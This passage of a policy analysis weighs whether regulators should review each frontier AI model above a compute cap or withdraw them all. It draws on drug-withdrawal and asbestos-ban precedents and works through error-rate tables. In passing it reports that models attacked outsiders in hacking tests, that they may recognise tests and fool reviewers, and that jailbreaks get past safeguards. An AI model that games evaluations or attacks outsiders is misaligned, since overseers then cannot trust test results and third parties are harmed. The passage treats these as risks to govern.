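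A regulator could avoid this problem with Mythos 5, because customers could move to Mythos 5.1. If the move cost them $50 million in total, and a catastrophe is valued at $13 trillion as in the earlier examples, withdrawal would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 260,000. Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked outsiders in AISI's scenarios, so a regulator could reasonably believe that withdrawal would reduce the risk by that much, even allowing for the chance that the model recognised the tests.

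Users of the best available model have no equal alternative, and a strict compute cap could prevent one from appearing for years. A regulator would then have to weigh a large benefit against a risk it couldn't measure, and the test used for drug withdrawals doesn't include a method for doing that.

An emergency suspension of Mythos 5 would probably fail on Califano's last consideration, which is whether other approaches could protect the public. Customers could run the model without open internet access, which would prevent most attacks on outsiders with much less disruption than removing it.

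### How far the comparison holds

Drug trials work because each patient is a separate observation. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). Tysabri's trials had about that many patients.

An AI-caused epidemic would affect the whole world at once, leaving no control group for comparison. Extra users therefore don't provide extra observations in the way that extra patients do for a drug. A regulator has to estimate the risk by combining estimates of its components, as Righetti did for engineered viruses. Aircraft engineers do this too, but they have decades of data on how often sensors and engines fail.

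In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell give this deep uncertainty about harm as one of several reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. Carpenter is a leading scholar of the FDA, so these doubts deserve some weight. They also argue that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance with a fixed dose, but a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and several companies may control those. They don't rule out approval for AI, and think better testing and experience with other rules could make it more workable.

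The drug test also depends on conditions of use, and a general-purpose model has few. Doctors prescribed Tysabri for a particular disease, but people use Fable 5 for spreadsheets, poems and network security. The model's benefits could far outweigh its risks in one use and fall far short of them in another. Blocking particular uses would often make more sense than making a single decision about the whole model, provided the blocks work.

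Most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it, and they can decide with a doctor whether the benefit is worth the risk. People who died in an AI-assisted epidemic would have had no such choice, and many of them might never have used the model. That is a reason to require stronger proof of safety for models than for drugs like Tysabri.

The withdrawal of the poultry antibiotic shows that drug law can deal with harm to people who don't use the drug. But in that case scientists could grow the resistant bacteria in a laboratory and estimate how many people the bacteria had infected. If the worst harm from an AI model has never happened, regulators have no cases from which to make such an estimate.

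Misuse of AI models is also harder to predict than a drug's side effects. Side effects don't depend on anyone's intent, so a rate measured in one year is a fair guide to the next, whereas the rate at which people get past a model's safeguards can jump within a day of someone publishing a jailbreak. Models can also detect that they are being tested, a problem that drug trials don't have.

In some ways models are easier to regulate than drugs. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found that in the typical study, doctors left 94% of side effects unreported. An AI developer can keep records of almost every request to a model on its own servers and search them later. Within hours, it can also repair or remove every copy it runs, while pharmacies and patients may hold a recalled drug for months. However, the developer's records have a large gap, because they don't show what users did with the answers.

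Others are more favourable to the comparison. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends borrowing heavily from the FDA, with developers carrying the burden of proof and regulators evaluating each model throughout its life. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious about copying the agency but values how it makes companies produce information about their products. Without the threat of losing access to the market, drug companies would have had much less reason to run expensive trials.

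That incentive is weaker for models already in use, because their developers have already entered the market. A regulator could restore it by letting an existing model stay in service for a limited time, with renewal depending on specific evidence. For example, the regulator could require a new laboratory trial with novices to assess the risk of biological misuse. The trial would update the 2025 result, though it wouldn't measure the chance of an epidemic.

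## Reviewing each model or applying one rule to all

Making renewal depend on new evidence assumes that somebody examines every model. States that agree on a compute cap could instead treat all above-cap models alike. They have five basic options:

1. Keep all. Every above-cap model stays in use, which is full grandfathering.
2. Remove all. Every above-cap model goes, whatever anyone knows about it.
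3. Remove if shown dangerous. Reviewers examine each model, and it stays unless they can show that it is dangerous.
4. Remove unless shown safe. Reviewers examine each model, and it goes unless its developer can show that it is safe.
5. Keep until a date. Every model stays until a date announced in advance, and then they all go.

The two kinds of review lead to different conclusions only when the evidence is inconclusive. For rare catastrophes, that may be the case for nearly every model.

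### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "speed limit 55" a rule and "drive safely" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Withdrawing every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would be a rule, while withdrawing every model that is "dangerous enough" would be a standard.

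A good rule is hard to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but it is then easy to apply. With a standard, lawmakers have less to do at the start, but somebody has to work out the answer in every case. Rules therefore save effort when the same question comes up thousands of times, as it does with speeding drivers. There are only dozens of above-cap models, and they differ a lot from one another, which is a reason to prefer a standard.

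The high stakes also favor reviewing each model. If each review cost $10 million, reviewing 40 models would cost $400 million, or about a day and a half's worth of the $100 billion yearly benefit in the earlier examples. At that price, the expense is hardly an objection, and mistakes and delays matter far more.

People can also learn a rule before they act, which is normally a large advantage. A rule adopted now would come too late to affect how developers trained the above-cap models, but customers would still benefit from seeing in advance which models they would lose.

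*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, describes how such rules go wrong. A 55 mph limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, yet it may still be better than "drive safely" because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A blanket rule for AI models would likewise withdraw some safe models and leave some dangerous ones in use. The question is whether reviewers judging each model would make fewer of these mistakes.

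### A worked example of errors

Suppose that 2 of the 40 models above the cap are dangerous enough to withdraw, but nobody knows which. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. Keeping all 40 leaves the 2 dangerous models in use, while removing all 40 takes away 38 safe ones. Reviewing each model leaves an average of 0.4 dangerous models in use (20% of 2) and removes an average of 3.8 safe ones (10% of 38).

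Reviewers would fail 5.4 models on average, of which only 1.6 would be dangerous. About seven in ten withdrawals would therefore be mistakes, even though reviewers judge about 90% of models correctly. Appeals could reverse many of these mistakes. Requiring a second, independent review to confirm each failure would reduce the number of safe models withdrawn to 0.4, but would leave 0.7 dangerous models deployed.

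Shifting the burden of proof works like changing the pass mark. The table adds a lenient review, which catches 50% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 2% of safe ones, and a strict review, which catches 95% and wrongly fails 40%. The last column shows when each option is best, based on how the yearly harm from leaving a dangerous model in use compares with the yearly loss from withdrawing a safe one.

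| Option | Dangerous models left | Safe models removed | Best if a dangerous model costs this many times as much as losing a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 2 | 0 | Under 0.8 |
| Remove if shown dangerous (lenient review) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5 |
| Review with the original error rates | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5 to 38 |
| Remove unless shown safe (strict review) | 0.1 | 15.2 | 38 to 228 |
| Remove all | 0 | 38 | Over 228 |

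With 40 models to choose from, losing one might cost its users only $1 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cost $13 trillion, a dangerous model that adds 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk has an expected cost of $13 billion a year. That is 13 times the cost of losing a model, and at that ratio the original review is best. If the model adds 1 percentage point, the ratio is 130, which favours the strict review.

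The last line of the table understates the cost of removing every model, because each loss costs more as substitutes disappear. If losing all 40 models would cost $100 billion instead of $38 billion, removing them all is best only when a dangerous model costs at least about 850 times as much as losing a single safe one. That corresponds to a yearly risk of about 6.5% from each dangerous model.

The table doesn't include keeping every model until a set date and then removing them all, because in any given year that has the same effect as either keeping all or removing all. It can do better than both only if something changes before the date, such as smaller models becoming good enough to replace the old ones.

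### When the same mistake affects every model

The averages hold whether or not the reviewers' mistakes are connected, but they probably would be. Reviewers would use much the same tests on every model, so if nobody had thought to test for some ability, they would miss it everywhere. Models that recognise tests could also fool all the reviewers in the same way. In the extreme case, the reviewers either catch both dangerous models or miss both, and they either pass all the safe ones or fail all of them:

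| Outcome of the review | Unconnected mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both dangerous models stay | 4% | 20% |
| At least one dangerous model stays | 36% | 20% |
| Every safe model goes | Almost 0% | 10% |

Whether the review's mistakes are connected can change which option is best, and shared mistakes sometimes favor the review. Suppose the danger is misuse, and criminals would all move to any dangerous model that stays, so the expected harm is $300 billion a year if either dangerous model remains. With unconnected mistakes, the review leaves 36% of that harm, or $108 billion, and costs users about $4 billion in lost safe models. The total of $112 billion is worse than the $100 billion cost of removing everything. With shared mistakes, the review leaves $60 billion of harm, and the 10% chance of losing every safe model adds an expected cost of $10 billion. The total is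 then $70 billion, which is better than removing everything.

If the danger is that models escape by themselves, the harm from two dangerous models adds up. If each dangerous model causes $150 billion in harm, the review costs $64 billion when its mistakes are independent and $70 billion when they are shared. Both figures are less than removing every model would cost.

But for a government that cares most about the worst outcome, removing all the models looks better the more the reviewers depend on the same tests. If the reviewers share mistakes, the chance that both dangerous models stay in use rises from 1 in 25 to 1 in 5, and both would then have an official pass. The government could reduce this problem by hiring several teams that don't share methods, but running the same tests again would help very little.

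### The Drug Efficacy Study

The United States has reviewed thousands of products that were on sale before the rules changed. From 1938, drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that drugs worked, including those already approved. By then the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973).

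The scientific review went quickly. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the National Academy of Sciences set up 30 panels of six experts, who worked from June 1966 to June 1969. They assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses and found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had completed 98% of the programme and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective. If that share applies to the 3,400 formulations, roughly 1,100 had to come off the market.

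Most of the delay came after the experts had reported. When the FDA published a poor rating, it gave the maker 12 months to find more evidence if the drug was rated "probably effective", six months if it was "possibly effective", and 30 days if it lacked substantial evidence. Sales continued during these periods. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a federal district court found that the FDA had left many drugs on the market even after their makers had failed to ask for a hearing in time. By February 1972 the agency still hadn't evaluated 814 of the 2,824 expert reports. The court ruled that it should set a deadline for the FDA.

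A year later the Supreme Court made the work easier. It confirmed that the maker has to show that a drug works, and that the FDA can refuse a hearing to a maker that offers no evidence of the required kind. (Hynson, the company in the case, had offered enough to get its hearing.)

Even so, the last cases are still open. In 2003, Syntho asked for a hearing about its hormone tablets for menopausal symptoms. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) reports that the FDA wrote in 2011 and again in 2025 to ask whether Syntho still wanted one. The company gave up its request in August 2025, and the FDA issued its decision in May 2026. The FDA has since postponed the decision's effective date twice, according to PolicyRisk's *KISUNLA Gets FDA Nod for Patent Extension Timeline* (2026). The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five other proceedings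 without a final decision, and the drugs involved may stay on sale until there is one.

The burden of proof was on the drug makers, but a maker could still profit from delay because its drug stayed on the market while the case was open. In an AI review, whether a model stays deployed in the meantime could matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. Delay would also do more damage, because a model dangerous enough to withdraw could cause a catastrophe during the proceedings, while a useless pill mostly wastes money and keeps patients from better treatment.

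The study's way of handling related drugs would carry over well to AI. Thousands of drugs had never had their own applications because they were copies or close relatives of approved ones, and the FDA applied each finding to the whole family. Reviewers of AI models could likewise test an underlying model once and then examine only the differences between its versions, such as the filters that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

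### The asbestos ban

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the burden of proof when it tried to ban asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes cancer. It started work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it counted them, and to cost $450–800 million.

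The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the EPA's asbestos ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. Because a ban is the most burdensome measure, the court required the strongest case for it. The EPA had compared a world without asbestos to a world with no new regulation. The court said the agency should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each.

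Under such a law, a government could suspend an AI model only after showing that neither tighter safeguards nor limiting access to approved users would be enough. Suspending 40 models would therefore require two analyses per model, or 80 in total, each open to challenge in court.

The court also faulted the EPA for not studying whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos ones. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA hoped to prevent, and the judges found its evidence on them the most impressive. A regulator that withdraws an AI model similarly risks moving users to a more dangerous one if it hasn't tested the models they will switch to.

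The asbestos ban would have cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved when averaged over all products, but $43–76 million per life for pipe alone. The blanket rule looked reasonable as a whole because banning asbestos brakes would have saved lives at a lower cost, which brought down the average. A product-by-product review would have assessed brakes and pipe separately.

After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to use this power to ban a chemical (Rothschild 2024). (Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one form of asbestos still in use.) Critics blamed the law, but Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, disputed their criticisms. The EPA had made avoidable mistakes, such as relying mainly, for some products, on exposure estimates whose method it didn't disclose until after the hearings. Still, an agency that needs ten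 years and a flawless record to remove one well-understood carcinogen is unlikely to remove many AI models.

The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* explains that only the 1989 rule's ban on new uses of asbestos survived. That is very close to a compute cap with grandfathering. Existing products stayed on the market because the EPA couldn't prove enough to remove them, not because anyone had found them safe.

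### The case for reviewing each model

Models above the compute cap differ widely in how dangerous they seem. In the UK institute's hacking scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A rule based on training compute can't distinguish between two such models above the cap, and it misses equally capable newer models that needed less compute. Reviewing each model also limits disruption. In the worked example, users keep 34 or 35 of the 40 models and can switch to one of those if theirs fails review.

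One reply is that the measured differences between models may be wrong, and some models may pass only because they are better at detecting tests. Another is that misusers can switch models too. If reviewers withdraw one dangerous model and miss another, criminals will switch to the one they missed. That reduces the benefit of withdrawing only some of the dangerous models, but it doesn't support keeping every model deployed.

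Review also creates uncertainty, because every company that depends on an above-cap model would have to plan for losing it, including the large majority whose models would pass. A published timetable with early results would reduce that uncertainty.

Reviewers would also have to decide on nearly equal models as a group, for the reason given in the earlier break-even example.

### The case for one rule

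The most obvious advantage of a blanket rule is speed, since one order could cover every above-cap model on the same day. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to answer a question about a single company. If five teams each needed eleven weeks per model, 40 models would take 88 weeks. But simpler tests are much faster (the UK institute spent four days on GPT-6.2 Astra), and reviewers could begin with the models that worry them most. A blanket rule can also be slow if it has to survive in court. The asbestos ban took ten years to write and never fully took effect. A ban enacted by a legislature would be harder to overturn.

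One rule may also be harder to lobby against, because it gives lobbyists fewer chances. A review of 40 models means 40 decisions, each worth billions of dollars to a company that knows more about its model than the reviewers do. The drug study involved 237 manufacturers, and the judge in the 1972 case couldn't understand why the FDA was so considerate towards them. But companies would lobby over a single rule too. Whether a model is above the cap can depend on how its compute is counted, so developers near the cap would push for a favourable method, and all developers would press for exemptions or a later date.

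The best argument for one rule is that it requires less trust between states. If each model were reviewed, the United States would have to accept a Chinese agency's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. Each would suspect the other of favouring its own companies. A rule based on training compute leaves less room for judgement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says the advantages of training compute include that it is objective and that others can verify it after training.

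That advantage is smaller for old models than for new ones, because perhaps nobody outside the company watched the old ones being trained. States could avoid the problem by naming the models in the treaty, much as the Washington Naval Treaty named ships. Anyone with an account could then check whether a listed model was still available, though not whether its developer was still using it internally. Somebody would first have to decide which models to list.

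Simple treaty rules are also easy to evade. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that travelled only part of an orbit before coming down, which the treaty didn't forbid. The two countries didn't agree on better wording until 1979. A state could evade a list of banned models by letting its companies release slightly altered versions under new names, or small models trained on the banned models' outputs.

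Joint review is possible in principle but awkward, because the most informative tests of a model's hacking ability need its safeguards switched off, and no government would hand a rival a model in that state. Testers from both sides could perhaps agree on methods beforehand, work on the developer's premises, and take away only the results.

### Mixed designs

States don't have to apply the same one of the five options to every model. MIRI's earlier treaty draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, bans large training runs, but two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council can authorise them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A treaty that removed all above-cap models could use the same kind of vote to bring some back.

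The effect of a two-thirds vote depends on what happens if it fails. On a council of fifteen, ten members have to agree, so six can block any proposal. If models are withdrawn unless the council exempts them, six members can keep a useful model out of service. If the default is that models stay in service until the council removes them, six can protect a dangerous one, and the states with the largest AI companies might well find six votes. The asbestos court similarly observed that the EPA's waivers for products without substitutes didn't preserve the status quo, because users had to persuade the agency to grant them.

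Temporary permits also combine the two approaches. The EPA considered banning some asbestos products quickly and phasing out the rest over ten years through permits when it first proposed its asbestos rule. An AI regulator could give every model above the cap a twelve-month permit and renew it only after a review. With 40 models, the regulator would have to decide on three or four a month.

The regulator would sometimes miss its deadline, so the law should say what happens then. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, until Congress began requiring a decision in 1962. Under MIRI's earlier draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP count as approved after 30 days without a response, though the inspectors can extend the period. Treating silence as approval seems acceptable for the weaker above-cap models. For the strongest, a permit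 should lapse unless the regulator renews it, because otherwise the developer would gain from every delay, as the drug makers did. But the regulator should also have to justify a long delay, since otherwise it could remove a model by failing to review it.

States could also apply different rules at different levels of compute or risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such proposals for new development. Tolga Bilge's would have a joint international laboratory do all development above 10^23 FLOP and would ban development completely above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, sets its levels by risk instead of compute and keeps its ban only until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. States could apply a similar system to finished models by exempting the weakest from review, reviewing most, and removing, until proven safe, any that reach a stated level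 of dangerous ability.

Reviewing the most capable models first would probably save the most time. If both dangerous models in the worked example are among the ten most capable, reviewing only those ten leaves 0.4 dangerous models in use, the same as reviewing all 40. It wrongly removes 0.8 safe models instead of 3.8, and takes a quarter of the work. If only one of the two is in the top ten, 1.2 dangerous models stay in use until reviewers reach the rest. The review order should therefore depend on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking rather than on a general capability score. Reviewers should also keep some early places for older models that have recently gained better tools.

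A regulator could quickly test its ranking by also reviewing a few models chosen at random from the bottom. If any of them proved dangerous, the regulator would need to change the ranking before reviewing more models.
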